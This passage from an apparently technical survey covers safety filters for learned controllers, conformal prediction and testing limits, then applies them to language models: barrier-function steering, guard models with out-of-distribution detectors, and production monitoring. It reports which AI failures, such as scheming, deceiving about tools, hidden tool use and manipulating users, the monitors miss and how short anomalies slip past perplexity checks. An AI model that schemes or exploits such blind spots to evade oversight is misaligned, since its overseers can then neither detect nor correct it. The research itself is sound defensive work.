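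The number *ε* is an upper limit on the estimation error for the current image. The constants *a* and *b* describe how quickly the terms of the condition can change between neighbouring states. If only the gap is uncertain, the rule for the car is equivalent to subtracting *ε* from the estimated gap. At 20 m/s and an estimated 60 metres, the original filter allowed the car to hold its speed. With an error limit of 5 metres, the car must brake at 1.25 m/s² or more.

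Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the Segway's position and tilt from a virtual camera. The Segway left its safe range of tilt with an ordinary filter but stayed within it with the new one. The new filter assumed an error of at most 0.2, but the largest error during its run was 0.201, so the assumption was slightly wrong even in the demonstration.

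Finding a valid limit is the hard part. Dean and colleagues model the error at a given state as at most

*Lγ* + *σ*/√*N*

where *N* is the number of training examples within a distance *γ* of that state, and *L* and *σ* are constants of the learning method. Four times as many nearby examples halve the second term. With no examples nearby, the formula gives no finite limit. They acknowledge that machine-learning theory usually bounds the average error, while a safety proof needs a limit at every state. They also assume that the state alone determines the image, so that the same position and speed always produce the same picture. Fog, a dirty lens or a low sun breaks this assumption.

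Yun and Azizan (2025) warn in *ATOM-CBF* that the true error can far exceed the assumed limit on unfamiliar images. Suppose the car's network overestimates the gap by 20 metres in fog, but the filter allows for an error of only 5 metres. A backup that waits until the last permitted moment starts braking at an estimated 45 metres, when the true gap is 25 metres. On a dry road, the car hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s.

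Yun and Azizan therefore let the margin grow with the network's uncertainty, which they can measure by training several networks and comparing their answers. They find the largest ratio of error to uncertainty on calibration data, then multiply the current uncertainty by that ratio during use. If the ratio is 2 metres per unit, raising the uncertainty from 1 to 10 raises the margin from 2 metres to 20. The filter can run without access to the correct answers. It kept a small race car and a four-legged robot safe in simulation.

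This margin has no formal guarantee, because several networks can agree on the same wrong answer. Yun and Azizan's calibration also leaves out examples whose uncertainty is far from the average, because an example with almost no uncertainty and a noticeable error would make the ratio enormous and the filter too cautious. But this kind of margin is least able to cover such confident mistakes.

Even a correct error limit can impair a robot's performance. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares two common approaches. One evaluates the condition at the estimated state and adds a margin. The other looks for a single command that is safe in every state the robot might be in. If the robot may be slightly left or right of a pillar's centre line, no single steering command suits both cases,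 and the robot may hesitate in front of the pillar.

The first of two proposed filters is a compromise. It assumes the worst case for the part of the condition that does not depend on the command, but uses the estimated state to predict the command's effect. A quick calculation can then often confirm that the chosen command is safe in every possible state. The second filter replaces the worst-case calculation with a trained network, which makes it faster and less cautious but removes the guarantee. The table shows results for a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables, based on 1,000 flights for each filter and error level.

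| Filter | Unsafe flights, error level 0.1 | Unsafe flights, error level 0.3 | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues, small margin | 0% | 15.5% | 0.51 ms |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues, large margin | 0% | 3.8% | 0.59 ms |
| One command for all possible states | 0% | 0% | 45.28 ms |
| Rober and colleagues, worst-case calculation | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
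| Rober and colleagues, trained network | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The filter that sought one command for all possible states failed to reach the goal in time on 2% to 3% of flights.

Rober and colleagues also tested the trained version on a robot dog that had to walk between two obstacles. The robot underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot collided in three of ten runs with the ordinary filter and in none with the new one. However, the researchers knew about both errors and had set the filter's limit to cover them. *VISION-SLS* (2026) describes a method that kept a small autonomous car safe in every test, compared with 93% for an earlier method. Its guarantee also holds only if the limit on the perception error is valid.

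Another option is to also model the camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) trains a network to generate the image that the camera would record in each physical state. A verifier can then analyse the complete loop of image, controller and plant. The certificates apply to the loop with generated images, not to the real system, and the paper tests how closely the two agree only by experiment. According to the paper, the generator may perform poorly with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting.

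### What samples can prove about the states between them

If engineers have no equations for the plant, they can record what it does in many states and check a certificate against the recordings. To cover the states between the recordings, they need a limit on how much the plant's behaviour can differ between nearby states. A Lipschitz constant provides this limit. A function has Lipschitz constant *L* if its values at two points never differ by more than *L* times the distance between the points.

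Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, use such a constant to obtain a worst-case guarantee from data, without equations for the plant. For a plant with two state variables, the method works as follows:

1. Engineers sample many states and record the next state *x*<sup>+</sup> that the plant reaches from each.
2. They connect the sampled states into a mesh of triangles and construct a barrier function *W* that is linear on each triangle. Here negative values of *W* are safe, the reverse of *h*.
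3. At every corner *x* of every triangle, they require *W*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) − *γW*(*x*) + *bLc* < 0.

In this condition, *c* is the length of the triangle's longest side and *b* is a limit on the slope of *W*. The program chooses *γ*, which is zero or positive, separately for each triangle. The penalty *bLc* accounts for the plant's possible behaviour between the corners. If the corners satisfy the condition with this penalty included, every state in the triangle satisfies the barrier condition, so a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

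This method needs a large amount of data. Strong and colleagues tested a nonlinear plant with two variables, each ranging from −1 to 1, and a Lipschitz constant of 4.05. Sampling at intervals of 0.02 required 10,201 recordings. The longest side of each triangle in the mesh was then about 0.028, so the next state could lie up to 0.115 away from the estimate based on the triangle's corners. Halving this uncertainty would take about 40,000 recordings. As with any grid, the number of recordings also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Building the mesh becomes difficult beyond about six variables, although newer methods can handle up to 17.

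Other methods that rely on Lipschitz constants need dense samples everywhere, but this one can concentrate them where the condition is hard to satisfy, often near the edge of the safe set. On the nonlinear plant, it found a larger safe set than a standard method that used the plant's equations.

The penalty also rules out some safe sets. At the edge of the safe set, *W* is zero, so its next value must be strictly negative, which means the system must move back inside. The car's braking set fails this test because a car on the edge that brakes fully stays exactly on the edge until it stops. The method therefore could not certify the set, however many recordings it used.

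Finally, the method assumes the Lipschitz constant is known. Engineers can estimate it from data, but the steepest change between recorded points is usually below the true maximum and never above it. Dean and colleagues estimated the constants for their Segway this way, from neighbouring points on a grid. If the estimate is too low, the penalty is too small, and the proof may miss an unsafe state. If a patch of ice began between two sampled positions, for example, the car's behaviour would change more abruptly there than anywhere in the recordings.

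### When a controller changes its own data

Conformal prediction requires exchangeable data instead of a plant model. A controller's actions influence the data it receives next, so its normal operation can violate this condition.

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, demonstrates the effect on a simulated joint that resists large movements more than small ones. The position *x* changed from one step to the next according to

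*x*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = 1.05*x*<sub>*k*</sub> + 0.15*x*<sub>*k*</sub>³ + *u*<sub>*k*</sub> + noise

A small network learned to assist a conventional controller from 150 steps of gentle movement, with a target that never went beyond 0.3. At 0.3, the cubic term contributes only about 0.004, so the network had almost no chance to learn it. When the network's weights were then fixed and the joint had to make larger movements, the joint went out of control in 64 of 100 runs. In the other 36, the average squared tracking error was 0.12. A network that kept learning in small steps reduced this to 0.004.

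Lippi also changed the task, so the experiment does not isolate the network's influence on its own data. A drawback of continued learning is that the network in use is no longer the one that engineers tested.

The same problem arises when people react to what the system does. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) considers a car that predicts a pedestrian's path and stays outside a zone around that path. Conformal prediction can set the zone's radius from recorded encounters. If pedestrians in the recordings stay close to their predicted paths, the car can shrink the zone and drive faster. But pedestrians may react differently to a faster car, in which case the recordings no longer represent their behaviour.

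Their solution is to change the car's plan in stages:

1. The car starts with a radius that is large enough to be safe, for example 2 metres.
2. It drives the same plan many times and records how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths. From these distances it calculates a conformal radius.
3. Before changing the plan, it adds a margin to that radius. The margin is the size of the planned change multiplied by a constant *β*, which limits how strongly pedestrians can react.
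4. It drives the new plan and repeats the process.

Suppose the recordings give a radius of 1.2 metres, and a change of 1 m/s² in the car's acceleration can shift a pedestrian's path by at most 0.4 metres. If the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.5 m/s², the radius becomes 1.2 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 1.4 metres. This radius is valid before any pedestrian has encountered the new plan. However, engineers need at least 150 runs of every plan if pedestrians may leave the zone in at most 10% of encounters and they want 95% confidence in the calibration.

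The constant *β* is again a Lipschitz assumption, here that a small change in the car's behaviour causes only a small change in the pedestrian's. This may not hold for a pedestrian deciding whether to cross, because a slightly slower car can change the decision from waiting to crossing. *β* would then have to be very large, and the car could hardly change its plan.

Other methods make different assumptions about the feedback. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the possible inputs into small regions and assumes that the distribution of errors stays fairly stable within each. Reweighting the old data, as under covariate shift, requires the ratio of new to old probabilities. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that the difficulty of evaluating such quantities has limited the use of these methods, particularly for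 high-dimensional data. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes methods whose guarantees cover only a long-run average or the eventual convergence of repeated updates, so they do not protect the first pedestrian who encounters a new plan.

A runtime monitor that intervenes changes the data it collects. If it brakes whenever a forecast predicts a collision, no collision happens, whether or not the forecast was right. Engineers cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the alarm was justified. They would need to simulate what would have happened without the braking.

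### Disasters too rare to count

Testing can replace a model only if failures are frequent enough to measure. The robot dog's ten runs without a collision are too few to rule out a high failure rate, as are the 14 F-16 scenarios in the previous section.

Suppose a regulator requires fewer than one fatal failure per billion hours, with 95% confidence. If failures occur independently at a constant rate *λ*, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e<sup>−*λT*</sup>. For the evidence to be strong enough, this probability must be at most 5% when *λ* is one per billion hours, which gives

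*T* = −ln(0.05)/10<sup>−9</sup> ≈ 3 billion hours

A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would need more than eight years to collect this evidence. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The calculation also holds only if the failure rate stays the same, and a software update or a change in traffic could alter it.

Conformal prediction has the same limitation. It needs 999,999,999 calibration runs to give an error bound that fails at most once in a billion forecasts, and even then the bound is only the largest error observed in those runs.

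Engineers can reduce the amount of testing by splitting the claim in two. They might show that the network fails dangerously at most once in 10,000 hours, and that the monitor and its backup fail to prevent an accident in at most one of 100,000 such failures. Together, these limits give at most one accident per billion hours. Testing the first claim takes about 30,000 hours of operation without a dangerous failure. Testing the second takes about 300,000 staged failures, all handled safely, which a simulator could provide. If each claim has 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence.

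But the staged failures have to resemble the real ones. In the runway study by Dario and colleagues, the monitor of the network's internal values caught a much smaller share of errors under strong noise than on ordinary images. A miss rate measured on one kind of failure may therefore be far too low for another.

A worst-case proof does not require accident counts, but its assumptions may still fail in rare cases. A proof that assumes a car can brake at 3 m/s² or more does not cover roads too slippery for that, and engineers need data to estimate how often the car will meet one. If that happened once in a million hours, even a correct proof could not by itself support a claim of one accident per billion hours.

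### The assumptions compared

Operating data can often show that an assumption has failed, but rarely that it will continue to hold, because the next road or image may be unlike all the earlier ones. The table lists each method's main assumption and whether a monitor can check it during use.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Can a monitor check them during use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex with a verified backup | The system never leaves the recoverable region, whatever the network commands | Accurate plant model and state; backup and switch run on time | Timing: yes. Model: partly, by comparing predicted and actual motion |
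| Control barrier function | The system never leaves the safe set | Accurate plant model and state; a safe action within the control limits | Partly, in the same way |
| Robust barrier function | The same, despite limited disturbances | A valid limit on the disturbance | It can detect a disturbance above the limit, often too late |
| Measurement-robust barrier function | The same, despite limited estimation errors | A valid limit on the error for every input | Only with an independent sensor |
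| Sample-based barrier function of Strong and colleagues | The system never leaves the safe set, including between samples | A valid Lipschitz constant; a plant that has not changed since sampling | It can find a violation but cannot rule one out |
| Online certificate check of Henzinger and colleagues | The certificate holds along the system's path for a short time ahead | Accurate plant model and state; checks finish on time | Timing: yes. Model: partly |
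| Fixed conformal bound | The error stays within the bound with a stated probability, averaged over runs | New runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs | A drift test can find evidence against it once outcomes arrive |
| Adaptive conformal bound | The long-run share of misses approaches the target | The true outcome arrives after every forecast | Yes |
| Activation-pattern monitor | An alarm means that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class had this pattern | A complete record of the training patterns | Not needed, but an alarm does not prove an error |
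| Conformal test martingale | A limited probability of ever raising a false alarm | Scores are exchangeable until a shift occurs | This is what the test examines, but it can miss shifts |
| Risk test with labels | A limited probability of ever raising an alarm without a harmful shift | Correct labels for randomly chosen cases | Yes, if engineers control which cases receive labels |
| Risk test without labels | The same, if the assumption holds | A stable relation between the substitute signal and the true errors | No, because checking it takes labels, and some concept shifts leave no trace in the inputs |

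## How far do these methods carry over to large language models?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network calculates a probability for every possible next token, a sampling program picks one according to these probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text. Statistical tests and detectors of unfamiliar inputs carry over to such models fairly easily, because they need only recorded inputs, outputs and scores. Simplex and barrier functions are much harder to transfer, because their proofs require engineers to write down a plant model, a state and an unsafe set.

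### What the proofs lack

In the car example, the state was the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle, equations described how braking changed both, and a collision counted as unsafe. A chatbot's plant, the system its outputs act on, is the person who reads its replies, and no equation predicts how that person will respond. If the language model works as an agent that uses software tools to carry out tasks, the plant also includes every file and website it can change.

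Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a language model's state. It could be the text so far, the activity of the network's neurons, or the condition of the files an agent has edited. Engineers also cannot define the unsafe set by a measurement, because the harm a text can do depends on who reads it. For example, information about the maximum dose of a medicine may be useful to a nurse and dangerous to someone in a crisis.

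### Barrier functions with a classifier as the safe set

Some researchers get around these gaps by treating the network's internal activity as the plant and using a classifier to define the safe set. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, follow this activity from one token to the next. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, follow it from layer to layer in an idealised transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The two designs therefore differ even on what counts as time:

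| | Car | BarrierSteer | Idealised transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | speed and gap | neuron values in one layer | lists of numbers that represent the tokens |
| Passage of time | driving | writing further tokens | moving through the layers |
| Control action | acceleration | a change to the neuron values | a change to the first token's numbers |
| Safe set | enough room to brake | neuron values that a classifier rates as safe | toxicity score of the last token below a threshold |

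BarrierSteer works in three steps:

1. Engineers run the language model on replies that people or an automated classifier have labelled safe or unsafe, and record the neuron values at every token.
2. They train a small network *b* to be positive for values from safe replies and negative for values from unsafe ones.
3. While the language model writes, a program computes *b* at each token. If *b* is negative, the program replaces the neuron values with the nearest ones that satisfy the barrier condition.

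The labels apply to whole replies. An unsafe reply of 200 tokens therefore supplies 200 unsafe examples, including its harmless opening words.

Suppose the boundary of the safe set is straight and *b* falls from 0.5 at the previous token to −0.2 at the new one. With *α* = 1, the barrier condition requires *b* to rise by 0.2 from its previous value, so the program substitutes neuron values for which *b* is 0.7. With *α* = 2, it substitutes values for which *b* is 0.9. A larger *α* therefore makes the correction stronger, whereas it made the car brake later. The effects differ because BarrierSteer acts only when *b* is negative. If the boundary is curved, as it usually is for a neural network, the calculation is only approximate.

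Developers may want to enforce several rules at once, for instance on privacy and on violence. Tran and colleagues combine their barriers into one:

*B* = −(1/*κ*) ln Σ<sub>*k*</sub> e<sup>−*κb<sub>k</sub>*</sup>

*B* is never larger than the smallest *b<sub>k</sub>*, so a state with *B* ≥ 0 satisfies every rule. But using *B* makes the program somewhat overcautious. If ten barriers all equal 1 and *κ* is 1, *B* is −1.3, and the program would correct a state that breaks no rule. Raising *κ* to 10 makes *B* 0.77.

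In tests on four families of language models, BarrierSteer substantially reduced the success rate of ten kinds of attack and computed its corrections 58 to 79 times faster than the closest earlier method, which has to run an optimisation during generation. However, Tran and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property. If the learned barrier *b* is positive for a harmful reply, the program leaves the reply unchanged, even though the mathematics is correct.

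### What the stricter margin guarantees

An ordinary barrier function allows the toxicity score to come arbitrarily close to its threshold. Singh and colleagues add a margin. They define *h* as the threshold minus the score, and use a function that grows without limit as *h* falls towards a chosen clearance *ε*:

*V* = ln(*h*/(*h* − *ε*))

Their filter limits how fast *V* can grow. They prove that *h* then never falls below the lower of its starting value and a chosen target level, both of which are above *ε*.

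Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a toy transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle. They defined "toxicity" as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the second token and a fixed safe direction. The threshold was 0.5, or 60 degrees, and the clearance of 0.1 lowered the limit to 0.4, or about 53 degrees. In 150 runs, the score never crossed the threshold with either the ordinary filter or the new one. The median closest approach to the threshold was 0.08 with the ordinary filter and 0.34 with the new one, but in 1.3% of the runs with the new filter, the score came within 0.1 of the threshold. The theorem assumes that the filter updates continuously, and they suspect this happened because their program updated it at intervals.

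The guarantee covers the toxicity score in this idealised model while the state stays in a region that engineers have checked. The model leaves out separate layers, rounding errors and the random choice of tokens, and Singh and colleagues say their results are "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM". The proof also excludes prompts that start too close to the threshold or move towards it too fast, and it assumes the filter can make corrections of any size.

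The filter needs a smooth classifier, so engineers may have to replace the original with a smooth copy. If the two classifiers' scores never differ by more than 0.03, then whenever the copy's score is on the safe side of the threshold by 0.1, the original's is too, by at least 0.07. But nobody has a comparable limit on the difference between a classifier's score and the harm a text could do.

### Guard models and unfamiliar failures

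A classifier is most likely to be wrong on text unlike its training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured this for guard models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe conversations with a language model. Existing guard models were trained on so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find one missing from their training data. The researchers therefore trained their own on about 85,000 conversations, leaving out seven kinds of failure to use only for testing.

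They then added two detectors of unfamiliar text. One measures the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's neuron values for a new conversation and those for safe training conversations. The other measures perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations gives the new conversation's words a low probability. The monitor adds a weighted detector score to the guard model's score. The researchers set the weight without unfamiliar examples and chose thresholds that flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

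The table shows the share of unsafe conversations that each monitor caught when built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

| Kind of failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With perplexity | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that bypass safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.1% | 70.0% |
| False claims about software tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
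| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Insecure program code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.6% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 43.1% | 45.7% |

The average includes the familiar failures. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the two detectors together raised the share from 31.3% to 39.2%. Larger guard models also did better, but adding detectors helped more than adding parameters. In another family of models, the best combination with 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat a plain guard model with 32 billion.

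The gains came from four of the seven kinds. No method that Feng and colleagues tried caught even 20% of the conversations with insecure code or deception about tools. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can hide a short anomaly. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 20%, the perplexity is 5. If five of those tokens instead have a probability of 0.1%, it rises only to 5.7. If 100 of the 200 tokens have a probability of 5%, as might happen in a reply full of unusual flattery, it rises to 10.

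An ensemble of five guard models, which used the highest of the five scores, did slightly worse than a single one because the five gave very similar scores. Training on more kinds of failure did not reliably help either. A guard model trained on six of the seven kinds was much better at detecting the seventh in some cases, such as scheming, but in most cases it did about as well as separate guard models that had each seen one of the six.

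The detectors also react to harmless changes. When safe conversations were translated into Swahili, a covariate shift, the guard model flagged none of them, but the version with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut this to 7.6% without reducing the share of failures caught. A developer who launches a service in a new country could therefore eliminate most of the false alarms quickly, but only after someone has confirmed that the flagged conversations are harmless.

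Even the 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations is a problem at scale. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and 100 of them contain an unfamiliar failure. At the average rates above, the monitor with both detectors would catch about 39 of the 100 instead of 31, but it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms a day.

### Tracking the error rate of a language model

Risk tests carry over with fewer changes, because they need only a loss between 0 and 1 for each case. Zhang and colleagues tried their combination of true and synthetic labels on a 2-billion-parameter language model that answered questions from five public test sets, including medical exams and common-sense puzzles. From step 200, they gave it harder questions, chosen because a larger model got them wrong.

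The synthetic labels brought the alarm forward by about 30 steps. Each step used one true label, so they also reduced the number of true labels needed before the alarm by about 30. Adjusting the weight of the synthetic labels during use, instead of keeping it fixed, brought the alarm forward by about 20 steps for a mid-sized labelling model and 11 for the strongest one. In runs without a harmful shift, the false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target.

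These questions have fixed answers, so wrong replies are easy to count. For open-ended conversations, developers would first have to decide what counts as an error, and people may disagree. The test also requires independent observations, but replies within one conversation are not independent. Developers would therefore have to treat each conversation as a single observation and would collect evidence more slowly.

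### Monitors in production

Developers already monitor language models in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that one advanced AI agent typically monitors another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them.

Anthropic also monitors the internal activity of its Claude models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company now runs production monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text. A reviewer may be able to see from the text what was unusual, which a single number such as a Mahalanobis distance does not show. But Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

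AISI is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with effectiveness and limits that are "poorly understood". It defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from the available evidence, what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

Replacing a language model with a newer version creates a further problem, because earlier sections assumed that the monitored network stays fixed. The new version's neuron values differ, so a monitor that reads them needs new calibration data. The written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested new models before release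 and found that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Developers therefore cannot assume that a monitor's measured error rates still apply after an upgrade, even if users keep asking the same questions.
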